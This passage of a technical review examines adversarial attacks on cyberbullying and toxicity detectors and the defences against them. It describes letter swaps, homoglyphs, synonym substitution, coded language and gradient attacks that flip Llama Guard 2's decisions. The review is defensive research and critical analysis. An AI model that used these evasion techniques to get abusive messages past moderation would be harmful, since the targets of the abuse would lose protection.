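In the Ask.fm collection, which supplied most of the bullying texts in the 2022 test, the bullying label also covers messages in which victims defend themselves or others defend them. Missing such a message counts as an error even though no bully has evaded the detector.

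Cyberbullying depends on who is targeted and how often, as well as on the wording of a message. Huang and colleagues describe pile-ons in which each message may look normal and only the pattern of who is writing to whom is unusual. For example, thirty classmates who each send the same girl a mild joke don't need to disguise any words.

### Replacing words without a search

TextFooler keeps trying replacements until the detector's decision changes. A bully may not get that much feedback, so Emmery and colleagues chose replacements without consulting the detector they were testing:

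1. A separate classifier, usually one trained on Formspring posts, ranks the words in a message by how much its own score changes when it leaves each one out. It selects one to three words on average.
2. A language model suggests replacements, which produces up to five altered versions of the message.
3. The target detector classifies the altered versions, whether or not the changes lower its score.

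Emmery and colleagues' main detector was a version of BERT they had trained on the merged collections. They altered only bullying messages. In one, the replacements for "dweeb" included "teenager", "dog" and "idiot", and those for "stupid" included "dumb", "foolish" and "ignorant".

| Source of replacements | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original messages) | 0.614 | 53.7% |
| WordNet synonyms and random edits | 0.598 | 49.8% |
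| HateBERT, a BERT trained on abusive text | 0.520 | 44.4% |
| BERT, word partly visible | 0.491 | 42.1% |
| HateBERT, words chosen by a toxicity classifier | 0.478 | 39.4% |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.458 | 39.0% |
| BERT, word partly visible, words chosen by a toxicity classifier | 0.439 | 36.2% |
| BART, another language model | 0.436 | 37.8% |

The F1 scores and recall figures come from separate experiments but show the same pattern. Random edits did little damage. When BERT replaced hidden words, recall fell from 53.7% to 39.0%, so the detector missed about 27% of the bullying it had previously caught. Using a toxicity classifier instead of the Formspring classifier to choose the words lowered recall further.

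That 27% is far below TextFooler's 87% success rate on short film reviews. The texts differ, but the lack of feedback probably explains much of the gap. The recall figures also treat each altered version separately. A bully who can try five versions needs only one to evade the detector, and Emmery and colleagues don't report how often at least one did.

A support vector machine (SVM) lost more recall than BERT. The SVM is an older kind of classifier, and here it relied on the presence of particular words and phrases. Part of BERT's advantage may come from the test itself, because the BERT detector and some of the replacements came from the same language model. The gap was smaller when the detector and the replacements did not share a model.

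Nobody checked whether the altered messages were still bullying. Emmery and colleagues used automatic similarity scores, which often fail to distinguish antonyms. For "I don't get why people like u", one of BERT's suggestions was "I don't get why boys hate u", which sounds more like sympathy than an insult. That suggestion scored 0.807, almost the same as the 0.809 for BERT's first choice, "I don't get why they want u". Some of the fall in recall therefore comes from messages that a good detector should not flag.

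### Training on the altered messages

Emmery and colleagues then gave the detector extra training on altered messages and tested it on kinds of replacement it had not seen in training. Training on BERT's replacements raised recall on the other kinds by an average of 15.8 percentage points, from about 40% to about 56%. This was slightly higher than the detector's recall on unaltered messages before the extra training. Training on random edits and WordNet synonyms worked well against the same kinds of changes, but changed recall by less than four points in either direction when a language model had replaced the words.

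The drawback was a drop of about 0.03 in F1 on ordinary text. F1 fell from 0.563 to 0.538 on the merged collections and from 0.621 to 0.581 on Ask.fm, but rose slightly on the small YouTube collection.

The extra training may also have raised recall simply by making the detector flag more messages of every kind. It increased the number of bullying texts in the training set from 4,789 to 28,148, while the number of harmless texts stayed at 72,243. A detector trained on a larger share of bullying texts tends to flag more messages, even if it has learned nothing about disguised insults. To tell whether the detector had learned to recognize disguised insults, Emmery and colleagues would have had to compare the detectors at the same false positive rate.

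The unseen replacements also resembled the ones used in training, since most came from similar language models and the same few classifiers were used to choose which words to change. The result is good evidence that training on one model's synonyms helps a detector handle another's, but it doesn't show how the detector would do against a person who looks for words it still misses.

### Searching for changes that work

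Juarez and colleagues used the detector's scores to guide their attacks. Their word attack follows TextFooler but takes its synonyms from Word2Vec. Their character attack replaces letters with homoglyphs, starting with the words that affect the score most, and keeps the replacements that lower the detector's confidence most. They tested both attacks on eight kinds of detector, most in several versions that represented the text differently.

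The table shows the success rates for some of these versions. XGBoost combines many decision trees, and the nearest-neighbour detector labels a text according to the seven most similar texts in its training data. A dash means the researchers considered the attack inapplicable.

| Detector | Words: Instagram | Words: Twitter | Words: Vine | Homoglyphs: Instagram | Homoglyphs: Twitter | Homoglyphs: Vine |
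|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 88% | 87% | 88% | 8% | 42% | 39% |
| LSTM | 73% | 59% | 64% | – | – | – |
| SVM, runs of characters | 82% | 62% | 63% | 13% | 28% | 24% |
| Naive Bayes, single words | 49% | 49% | 35% | 44% | 32% | 16% |
| XGBoost, single words | 41% | 38% | 57% | 7% | 19% | 16% |
| Nearest neighbours, word pairs | 6% | 16% | 25% | 2% | 49% | 12% |
| Random forest, single words | 3% | 28% | 15% | 1% | 19% | 8% |
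| CyberBERT | 12% | 15% | 10% | – | 10% | 8% |

The word attack nearly always fooled the GRU network and rarely fooled CyberBERT. Homoglyphs were usually less effective. Against most detectors, they worked better on tweets than on long threads, probably because one unreadable word matters more in a tweet of 13 words than in a thread of several hundred.

The paper by Juarez and colleagues is inconsistent in places. They give 44% in the abstract as the highest success rate for character attacks, but their table has 49% for nearest neighbours on Twitter. They also write that CyberBERT had the best F1 on Twitter, at 78.92%. In their table its F1 is 0.75, slightly below XGBoost's 0.76, and 0.79 is its recall. They say in the abstract that adversarial training can improve robustness, but they report no experiment on it in the paper, and their poster lists more work on adversarial training as a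 future step. These inconsistencies don't change the overall findings, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between detectors.

### What the success rates leave out

A detector that attacks rarely fool may still not be useful. On Instagram, the word attack fooled the nearest-neighbour detector only 6% of the time and XGBoost 41% of the time. But the nearest-neighbour detector's recall was only 0.39 before the attack, compared with 0.65 for XGBoost. If the attack works equally well on bullying and harmless threads, the nearest-neighbour detector would catch 37% of the bullying under attack and XGBoost 38%. XGBoost would also catch much more without an attack, and fewer of its flags would be wrong.

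The attack may not work equally well on bullying and harmless tweets, though. Juarez and colleagues counted any change of label as a success, including when the detector started to flag a harmless tweet, and they don't report the two directions separately. Only 19% of their tweets are bullying. If they attacked every tweet that CyberBERT had classified correctly, about 83% of those tweets were harmless. A success rate of 15% could then mean that anywhere from none to 89% of the bullying tweets got through. Neither extreme is likely, but the overall rate is a poor measure of how often a bully would evade the detector.

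On Instagram and Vine, the attack could change any word in a thread, including words in other people's comments. Instagram threads in this dataset average 70 comments, and a bully writes only some of them. The attack on the GRU also took an average of 2,568 queries per Instagram thread, and no bully can post a whole thread that many times. In these respects, the test was harder on the detectors than real life would be. Letting the attacker change only one person's comments would have been more realistic.

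It is also unclear whether the altered texts were still abusive. In one of the paper's examples, the attack replaces "POS", short for "piece of shit", with "controversial" in a tweet about the US president. "This controversial President" is hardly an insult, so a detector would be right not to flag it. Another example is a film review, "I absolutely loved this film!". The predicted labels in these examples are positive, neutral and negative, which fit a sentiment classifier better than a bullying detector. The examples may only be illustrations, but the paper reports no human check of the altered texts.

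### CyberBERT's apparent resistance

Of the detectors that Juarez and colleagues tested, CyberBERT seems to offer the best combination of accuracy and resistance to attacks. However, it processed at most 30 tokens of each text. This is enough for most tweets, but the Instagram threads average 590 words and the Vine threads 412. CyberBERT therefore processed about 5% of an average Instagram thread. If it used the start of each thread, as such models usually do, that was perhaps the caption and the first few comments.

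CyberBERT read only the start of each thread, so changes further down couldn't affect its decision. This may partly explain the attacks' low success rates on Instagram and Vine. A bully who commented further down wouldn't need to disguise anything. CyberBERT's recall on Instagram was still 0.73, which is surprising. Captions and early comments may reveal which kinds of post attract bullying, but Juarez and colleagues didn't test this.

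The Twitter results largely avoid this problem, but a success rate of 15% is oddly low. An attack with access to the detector's scores should do better than one without it, yet this rate is below the 27% loss in the 2022 test. The different datasets may explain some of the gap, as may the harmless tweets, which are probably hard to make look like bullying by swapping synonyms. The attack may also have been weak. Juarez and colleagues limited the number of queries, and the attack on CyberBERT used an average of 142 per tweet.

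The dashes in the table may hide successful attacks. The LSTM has dashes because the homoglyphs produced only unknown tokens, but "idiiot" gets past the toy classifier by becoming an unknown token. The researchers could have sent the altered texts to the LSTM anyway and counted how many it still flagged. The table includes homoglyph results for the GRU, even though its vocabulary was also limited, to 10,000 words. CyberBERT has a dash for Instagram. On Twitter and Vine, where only some of the altered tokens were in its vocabulary, the researchers may have left out the attempts that produced unknown tokens. If so, the true success rates there could be higher than the reported 10% and 8%.

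### Detectors described as robust

Some newer papers present cyberbullying detectors meant to withstand attacks, but test them on data other than attacks. *ORBIT-CL* (Alqaraleh, 2026) describes a detector that restores some disguised letters, such as "1" for "i", and is trained on text with random character noise. As the noise increased, an ordinary RoBERTa classifier's F1 fell from 0.64 to about 0.40, while the new detector's stayed above 0.85. The paper concludes that the detector effectively neutralises such attacks.

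The test texts came from HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, so the results don't measure how well the detector finds repeated abuse of one person. The detector had also been trained on the kind of noise used in the test. The TextBugger experiments showed that random noise is much easier to withstand than an attacker who looks for weak points.

In *Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting Adversarial Cyberbullying and Hate Speech*, Azumah, Elsayed and colleagues (2024) ran a spellchecker over tweets and then classified them with 87.57% accuracy. The tweets came from a collection of hate speech and offensive language, and the researchers didn't add any disguised insults. They didn't compare results with and without the spellchecker, so readers can't tell from the accuracy whether spellchecking helped.

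### Whole conversations

A detector that reads conversations can use evidence from several messages, but this also gives a bully more ways to evade it. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes a user of the game platform who sent "what's your" and then "n@me" as separate messages after the filter had blanked out an earlier one. A test that alters one message at a time doesn't cover this kind of evasion.

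*Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test on conversations. Its detector, BRACE, checks dialogues in Chinese, English and Spanish for pornography, gambling, violence, suicide and other illegal content, with no separate category for cyberbullying. The researchers altered 500 dialogues in several ways. Deleting 30% of the characters lowered F1 from 0.858 to 0.776, and TextFooler succeeded only 6% of the time. Replacing Chinese words with English ones or with their spelling in Latin letters made almost no difference, but about half of the full dataset is in English, so these replacements presumably left many of the dialogues unchanged.

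BRACE was resistant to changed words but poor at using context. Yu and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of dialogues in which both dialogues end with the same message. The earlier messages show that the speaker is reporting or opposing something harmful in one dialogue and supporting it in the other. Of the seven models tested, including several versions of BRACE, none classified both dialogues correctly in more than two pairs. Random guessing would get about 15 pairs right. The models also flagged between 55% and 72% of the harmless dialogues. The researchers wrote and labeled the dialogues themselves, so the exact figures may differ for real conversations, but scores this far below chance mean that the models hardly used the context correctly.

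Context matters just as much in cyberbullying. "Everyone loved your singing" may be a compliment or the tenth joke about a humiliating video. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT's recall fell from 60.1% to 25.3% for abuse that depended on previous messages. A bully can exploit this by referring to an earlier insult instead of repeating it.

Repeated messages can help the detector by giving it more chances to catch the bully. If it has a 39% chance of catching each disguised message, as in the 2022 test with BERT's replacements, and these detections are independent, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one of five. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a bully who finds a wording that works can use it again. In the worst case, all five messages get through. Neither the 2022 test nor the 2025 one measured how often a detector recognises a campaign after the bully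 has disguised the messages.

### Languages other than English

The two tests on cyberbullying detectors used English text or English-language tools, and their results may not hold in other languages, where attacks need different resources and writers have different ways to disguise a word. In Arabic, for example, an attacker can add or change the marks that indicate vowels, which *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) mentions among the kinds of noise used in character attacks. According to *destroR* (2025), which introduces attacks on Bangla classifiers, Bangla lacks the lexical databases that English attacks rely on, and its writers often mix languages and alphabets.

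Ordinary detection research is also scarcer in these languages. *Enhanced Arabic-language cyberbullying detection* (Aljohani, 2025) describes studies of Arabic text as particularly rare. Apparently nobody has published an attack on an Arabic or Bangla cyberbullying detector.

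## Defences and their costs

An operator can repair a disguised message before the classifier processes it, train the classifier on disguised messages, switch to a model that works from characters or bytes, or change the internal workings of a trained model. All of these have raised accuracy under attack in experiments. But a defence is an improvement only if harmless messages still get through, because a classifier can catch every disguised insult by flagging everything.

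### Normalisation

Normalisation turns altered text back into standard spelling and characters. A simple version, far cruder than Samurai's correction module, has three steps, shown here on "1d.iiot":

1. Replace look-alike characters with the letters they resemble: "id.iiot".
2. Remove symbols from inside words: "idiiot".
3. Change unknown words to the nearest dictionary word: "idiot".

The toy classifier can then recognise the insult, but the same steps can damage harmless text. For example, step one can turn "b4" (short for "before") into "ba", which step three can turn into "bad".

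Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, put a filter in front of Perspective. The filter searches each comment for approximate matches to a list of toxic terms, allowing for look-alike characters, inserted punctuation and repeated letters. It replaces each match with the plain spelling and sends the result to Perspective.

They tested the filter on 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website and generated 1,000 disguised versions of each at two strengths. The weaker disguise produced spellings such as "!d10ts", and the stronger one produced "i;;d-I0t_5". Without the filter, Perspective's average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments under the weaker disguise and for 22 under the stronger one. With the filter, the average stayed within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments under the weaker disguise and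 20 under the stronger one, and the largest remaining drop was 0.26.

The filter roughly doubled the processing time. A bigger concern is that the researchers took the list of toxic terms from the same 24 comments they tested the filter on, so the list already contained every insult the filter had to find. An operator could use a much longer list, but each added term makes it more likely that a harmless word will match by accident. The researchers didn't run the filter on ordinary harmless comments, so its false positive rate is unknown. They also left swapped letters for future work, although "stuipd" was among the spellings that had fooled Perspective in 2017.

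Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a neural network to work out what a misspelled word means from the rest of the sentence, which a list can't do. The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, then predicts the correct word from the whole sentence. "Idiot" and "iidot" have the same representation, so swapping inner letters has no effect on the prediction.

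They placed this word recogniser in front of a BERT classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The attack could add, drop, replace or swap letters inside a word, and tried the possible edits until one changed the decision. The table shows the classifier's accuracy. The three versions of the recogniser differ in how they handle words they can't identify.

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
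|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Open-source spelling corrector | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, leaves unknown words alone | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, passes unknown words to a second recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, replaces unknown words with "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The last version reduced the success rate of a one-letter attack from 49% to 15% and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by two percentage points. It got 10.6% of altered words wrong, compared with 6.9% for the version with a second recogniser. But it gave the attacker fewer options, because it replaced every word it failed to identify with the same neutral "a".

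Replacing unrecognised words with "a" suits film reviews, where other words usually still reveal the writer's opinion, better than it suits abuse detection. If the recogniser doesn't identify "idiiot" and replaces it with "a", it removes the insult that the detector needs to find. A detector's operator would probably do better with the second recogniser. Replacing unknown words also damaged some correctly spelled names. In another task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84%.

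Even a recogniser that uses context can't resolve every misspelling. In "You are so fst", the last word could be "fat" with a neighbouring key pressed by mistake or "fast" with a letter missing, and both fit the sentence. Suppose 100 pupils send this message after a school race, 95 meaning "fast" and five meaning "fat". A recogniser that always chooses "fat" catches the five insults but produces 95 false positives. Always choosing "fast" avoids the false positives but misses all five insults, and a bully who notices can keep using the spelling. No rule based only on spelling can be right in both cases, though more information about the conversation would help.

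### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier rather than the message. In the basic form, developers attack the classifier, add the successful attacks to the training data with the correct labels, and retrain the classifier. They can repeat this several times.

The toy classifier shows why adversarial training works best against familiar attacks. If training gives "idiiot" a weight of +3, the classifier catches that spelling, but the other 284 strings that one edit can produce still have a weight of 0. Two edits can produce tens of thousands of strings. A modern model can partly generalise from one misspelling to similar ones. Pruthi and colleagues found that adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy by just 1.2 percentage points under a one-letter attack and lowered it under a two-letter attack. The retrained models handled the misspellings in their training data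 but failed on newly attacked words.

Defences look more effective when the test resembles the training data. Training on one language model's word substitutions helped a cyberbullying detector against substitutions from similar models. However, models can still misclassify text disguised in ways they were trained on. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), a model trained and tested on the same five categories of disguise misclassified 27% of texts with sound-based respellings, 35% of those with altered spacing or syllables, and 36% of those with inserted symbols and emojis.

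Adversarial training also has a white-box form, which changes the training objective so that the model learns to withstand small, damaging shifts in its input (*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, 2025). Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared this with adding attacked texts to the training data. Their own attack uses the model's gradients to choose replacement words. In one example, it got an insult past a classifier by changing "observations" to "terms" and leaving "imbeciles" in place.

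The table shows the accuracy of their RoBERTa classifiers on two datasets. One contains online comments collected by Jigsaw, and the other, ToxiGen, contains machine-written statements about minority groups.

| Training | Comments, unaltered | Comments, attacked | ToxiGen, unaltered | ToxiGen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 0.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Changed training objective | 94.9% | 69.0% | 86.9% | 38.7% |
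| Attacked texts added | 83.6% | 59.1% | 86.5% | 58.9% |

Adding attacked texts to the training data worked well on ToxiGen and did not reduce accuracy on unattacked texts. On the comments, that accuracy fell by almost 11 points. Only 7.9% of these comments are toxic, too few to account for all of the retrained classifier's mistakes, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 9% of the harmless ones as toxic.

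Changing the training objective avoided this drawback, but the result was unstable. The 69.0% accuracy on attacked comments comes from the first of ten rounds of training. Accuracy fell to 12.4% after the second round and never again rose above about 32%.

These gains are much larger than the 1.2 points in the film review test, perhaps partly because the test methods differed. Pruthi and colleagues searched for new misspellings that fooled the defended classifier. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report no new attack on the retrained classifiers, so their figures mainly show that attacks prepared for the original classifiers work less well on the retrained ones.

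### Models that read characters or bytes

A model that reads characters or bytes has no unknown words. It receives the individual letters of "idiiot", so it can in principle learn that the word resembles "idiot". The byte-based model that Lees and colleagues built for Perspective performed better than the models it was compared with when letters were randomly replaced, but it still lost accuracy.

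Retraining the byte-based model on comments in which 30% of the letters had been replaced with substitutes raised its AUC on such comments to 86.0, matching its level on undisguised comments before retraining. AUC is the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A model that reads word pieces, retrained in the same way, reached 84.5, which was 2.1 points below its original level. Both the byte-based design and the retraining therefore helped, but training and testing used the same table of substitutes.

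The replacements in this test were random. An attacker who searches for the most damaging edit can exploit a character-based model's sensitivity to letters. In the experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, one well-chosen edit lowered the accuracy of a word-based film review classifier from 79.2% to 58.6%, and that of a character-based one from 70.3% to 32.6%. A word-based model treats most misspellings as the same unknown token, while a character-based model processes each one as a different input, so the attacker has more distinct inputs from which to choose the most damaging.

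This seems to conflict with the 2018 hate speech tests, in which character-based detectors withstood removed spaces far better than word-based ones. However, those tests applied the same fixed changes to every text and didn't search for the most damaging one. The tasks also differ, because a film review contains many words that indicate an opinion, so losing one to the unknown token may not matter, while a word-based detector can lose the only insulting word in "You are an idiot". Character-based models are therefore probably still the better choice for short insults, but they need testing against attacks that search for the most damaging change.

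Byte-based models also have to process longer inputs. "You are an idiot" is four words but 16 bytes. Lees and colleagues reduced the extra work by merging neighbouring bytes inside the model, and the version they deployed took about 200 milliseconds per request. On English comments, their model had a slightly lower AUC than a BERT model with a vocabulary built for online comments (97.7 compared with 98.2). Averaged over 12 languages, its AUC was much higher (91.9 compared with 84.0).

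A model that reads bytes gets no direct information about what characters look like. The Latin "o" is one byte and the Cyrillic "о" is two different bytes, so the model has to learn from examples that people see the same letter. Reading bytes also doesn't help with correctly spelled synonyms such as "dolt".

### Switching off attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tried to repair classifiers without retraining them. BERT and RoBERTa each contain 144 attention heads, components that determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words in the text. They switched off one head at a time by setting its output to zero, then checked whether the classifier did better on attacked texts.

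Switching off one head in the RoBERTa classifier for comments raised accuracy on attacked comments by 70.4 percentage points, from almost zero. The result held up when the head was chosen using half of the attacked comments and tested on the other half. Switching off two heads lowered accuracy on unaltered comments by only 0.6 points. Another experiment in the same study shows that, despite these results, the method is not a better trade-off than adversarial training for an operator worried about bullies.

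In that experiment, they varied the share of toxic comments in the test and measured the effect of switching off two heads:

| Toxic share | Gain on attacked comments (points) | Loss on unaltered comments (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 48.6 | 19.5 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 36.9 |

These figures are enough to calculate the effects on harmless and toxic comments separately. If the gain is H points for harmless comments and T points for toxic ones, the first row gives 0.9H + 0.1T = 87.1 and the last gives 0.1H + 0.9T = 9.9. H is therefore about 97 and T about 0, which also fits the middle row. For unaltered comments, the same calculation gives a loss of about 41 points on toxic ones and a small gain on harmless ones.

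Switching off the heads corrected nearly all the harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic. But it recovered almost none of the toxic comments that the attack had hidden, and it made the classifier miss many more unaltered toxic comments. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the heads detect toxic text, which would explain these effects. The increase in missed comments looked small in the first test because so few of the comments were toxic.

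The method did help against hidden abuse on ToxiGen, where the same calculation gives a gain of about 40 points on toxic texts for RoBERTa and about 13 for BERT. But the researchers again used attacks prepared for the unmodified classifier, and someone with full access could rerun the attack on the modified one.

The benefit of switching off heads also varied widely between the groups that the texts mentioned. With two heads switched off, BERT's accuracy on attacked comments rose by 49.7 points for comments that mentioned Black people, 57.5 for those that mentioned white people, and 90.0 for those that mentioned Hindus. On ToxiGen, the smallest gain was 9.8 points, for statements about Chinese people, and the largest gains, for statements about Native Americans, were above 40. Several groups, including Hindus, had fewer than 30 attacked comments, so their figures are unreliable.

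These differences measure how well the repair worked for each group, not how often the original attacks succeeded. Since the repair of the comment classifiers mostly helped harmless comments, part of the variation may reflect how many of each group's comments were toxic. Even so, a defence that works well on average may do little for some groups, so an operator should check the results for each group separately.

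### Large language models as moderators

A large language model can moderate messages without special training. The operator gives it a definition of abuse and the message, then asks for a label. Its training data includes a great deal of slang and misspelling, so it may recognise disguises that were absent from a smaller classifier's training data. Huang and colleagues, who reviewed this approach for cyberbullying, list robustness to attacks among the areas that still need work.

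GPT-5-mini's ordinary accuracy is good but not exceptional. Becker and colleagues used it to label 7,838 texts written by language models. It flagged 91.8% of the texts that people had labelled hateful, and 81.7% of the texts it flagged were hateful according to people. Its F1 score of 0.865 was about the same as the published score of TweetHate, a much smaller specialised classifier. Its most common mistake was labelling harmless texts as hateful. Its F1 scores were about 0.76 on texts about Asian and Black people, compared with 0.96 on texts about Christians.

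Those texts were not deliberately disguised. The same study's best evidence on disguised text concerns omni-moderation, a moderation model that OpenAI built on GPT-4o. DeepWordBug, the 2018 attack that changes letters, was the least successful of the attacks, but it got past the model 67% of the time on the fairer of two samples. In a small manual check, about eight in ten of the successful texts were as hateful as before. If that share is typical, more than half of DeepWordBug's attempts got past the model with the text as hateful as before.

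Attacks nevertheless succeeded less often against Omni-moderation than against its predecessor, by about five percentage points on average. The improvement was clearest against a version of TextFooler that could not change the words naming the targeted group, where the success rate fell by 13 points. The unrestricted version succeeded slightly more often against the new model than the old one, but it often changed the name of the group, so the model may have been right not to flag the altered text.

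The paraphrasing attack used another language model, BLOOMZ-3B, to reword the hateful text. It needed only about 16 queries on average, whereas most other attacks needed more than 100, but it succeeded less often and the rewording frequently changed the meaning. Of ten paraphrases that got past Perspective, four were no longer hateful and five no longer targeted the same group. BLOOMZ-3B is a small, older model, so a stronger one could probably preserve the meaning better.

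Careful rewording can also hide the hostility altogether. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, turned explicit hate into calm arguments. An argument might combine the claims that groups that increase crime harm the community and that a certain group increases crime in the town, leaving readers to conclude that the group should go. Specialised classifiers, general language models and safety models all did worse on 4,745 such texts than on explicit hate. Part of that drop arose because the researchers kept only arguments that had passed a safety filter. The results still show that general language models miss some hostility that contains no rude wording. Flagging more of these texts would also risk flagging ordinary political arguments.

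Coded language is a different problem because the reader has to know or guess what a word stands for. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 whether posts from TikTok and Bluesky contained coded expressions. The 2,000 posts covered all kinds of sensitive subjects, not just abuse, and about 45% contained a code. The models classified about 79% to 82% of the posts correctly without further help, and about 83% to 84% when given a description of 11 ways to encode a meaning, such as sound-alikes, emojis and borrowed names.

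The models did less well at finding the coded expressions themselves. Sonnet 4.6 did best, finding 66% of them with the description. The description raised the share GPT-5.4 found from 48% to 62%, but the share of its findings that were correct fell from 79% to 71%. Descriptions from older studies, which covered fewer kinds of code, sometimes made the models less accurate than no description. Once a model finds a code, a moderator still has to decide whether its meaning is abusive.

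Attackers can also exploit a language model's internal workings. Furniturewala and Zubiaga had full access to Llama Guard 2, a moderation model with eight billion parameters, and changed its decision on 80% of 2,000 ToxiGen texts. When they switched off one attention head, the model's accuracy on attacked texts rose from 3.3% to 40.6%, but they did not measure the effect on ordinary text. Attacks prepared for BERT and RoBERTa, which require no access to Llama Guard 2, changed its decision on only 8% to 15% of ToxiGen texts overall, but on 31% to 42% of the toxic ones.

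Commercial moderation services also risk false positives. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five of these services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All five missed too much implicit hate and flagged too many posts that argued against hate or used reclaimed slurs. They often treated words for groups, such as "black", as a sign of hate. Making such a service stricter to catch more disguised abuse would probably silence more of the people the abuse targets.

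Altering language to avoid detection usually makes it harder to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes this trade-off for people who still want to reach a broad audience. But a bully may need only one person to understand, so a private nickname can be enough, and a language model that sees only the message has no basis for flagging it.

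## Proofs that cover a limited set of changes

A defence that has withstood every attack tried so far might still fail against the next one. Certified robustness instead requires a proof that no change from a defined set can alter the classifier's decision on a given text. Such a proof can establish immunity, but only to the changes it covers. Researchers have produced these proofs for small changes to words and letters, mostly in news stories and reviews.

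### Why testing can't cover every version

Suppose a message has ten words and each word has eight acceptable substitutes. Counting the original word, each position has nine options, so the message has 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, versions. Checking them all at a thousand per second would take 40 days. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used a similar rule on IMDB film reviews, and the median review had 10^31 versions.

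The number of possible misspelled versions also grows quickly as typos are added. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) let each letter change only to one next to it on the keyboard, but a single sentence from a film review could still have 206 versions with one typo and 1.4 million with three.

They could still check all of those versions by brute force, and the results show how much an ordinary attack can miss. They had adversarially trained one of their classifiers with HotFlip, the attack that uses gradients to choose letters. When HotFlip attacked this classifier with up to three typos per sentence, its accuracy was 74.9%, but it classified every version correctly for only 25.8% of the sentences. HotFlip missed, for example, the change from "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times".

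### A proof for the toy classifier

Checking the toy classifier doesn't require brute force, because its score is the sum of the words' weights. The lowest score that any combination of substitutes can produce is the sum of the lowest weights available at each position. For the ten-word message, finding that sum means looking up 90 weights instead of scoring 3.5 billion sentences.

Suppose "dolt" is the only listed substitute for "idiot", and the other words in "You are an idiot" have no substitutes. With its earlier weight of +0.5, "dolt" lowers the score to 0.38, below the threshold of 0.5, so the message gets no certificate. If training raises the weight of "dolt" to +1.5, the lowest sum is 0.5 and the lowest score is 0.62, so no listed substitute can get the message past the detector.

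The proof doesn't cover "moron", which isn't on the list and still lowers the score to 0.27. The developers could add it to the list and retrain the classifier, but every word they add has to be an insult. If the list included "genius", they could certify the message only if the classifier also flagged "You are a genius".

Another idea is to treat all similar words as the same word, so that swapping them has no effect. Jia and colleagues found that this would destroy too much information. Linking each word to similar words, and those to words similar to them, put 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

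### Carrying the bounds through a network

A neural network combines words in several layers, so nobody can read off the lowest score from a list of weights. Interval bound propagation, the method in both 2019 papers, instead computes a range for every number inside the network:

1. The network represents each word as a list of numbers. For each number in the list, find the lowest and highest values among the word and its substitutes.
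2. Work out the lowest and highest values that each unit in the first layer could take. Where a unit adds up weighted inputs, its lowest value comes from the low end of inputs with positive weights and the high end of inputs with negative weights.
3. Use those ranges to compute the ranges in the next layer, and continue to the output.
4. If the lowest possible score is still at or above the threshold, the flagged message has a certificate.

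Unlike the toy proof, this calculation can be too pessimistic. Suppose unit A equals the weight of the insult, unit B equals that weight minus 1, and the network's final sum is A − B. The sum is always 1 and the score 0.73, whichever insult the writer chooses. If the weight can be anything from 1.5 to 3, A ranges from 1.5 to 3 and B from 0.5 to 2. The method combines the lowest A with the highest B, although no word produces both, and gets a sum of −0.5 and a score of 0.38. It therefore can't certify the message, even though no listed substitute changes the score.

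This slack grows with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges become too wide to be useful for BERT. The 2019 papers used much smaller networks and trained them to keep the ranges narrow by penalising the worst result within the range as well as ordinary mistakes.

The table shows the effect of this training on one network that Jia and colleagues tested on IMDB reviews. The attack column gives the network's accuracy when a genetic algorithm searches for word substitutions that cause errors. The share of reviews that the network classifies correctly in every version lies between the figures in the two columns.

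| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Randomly altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

However, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. In the typo experiment, the classifier got 73.1% of sentences right in every version after the corresponding training, compared with 25.8% after adversarial training, but its accuracy on unaltered sentences was 74.2% instead of 79.0%.

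### Random masking

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of depth by treating the network as a black box. Its method, RanMASK, makes many copies of a message, hides randomly chosen words in each copy, and has the network classify what is left. The most common label becomes the final classification. An attacker who changes a few words can affect only the copies in which at least one of those words is still visible.

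Suppose a message has n words, each copy shows k of them, and the attacker changes d. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the visible words, and C(n − d, k) of them avoid all the changed words. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

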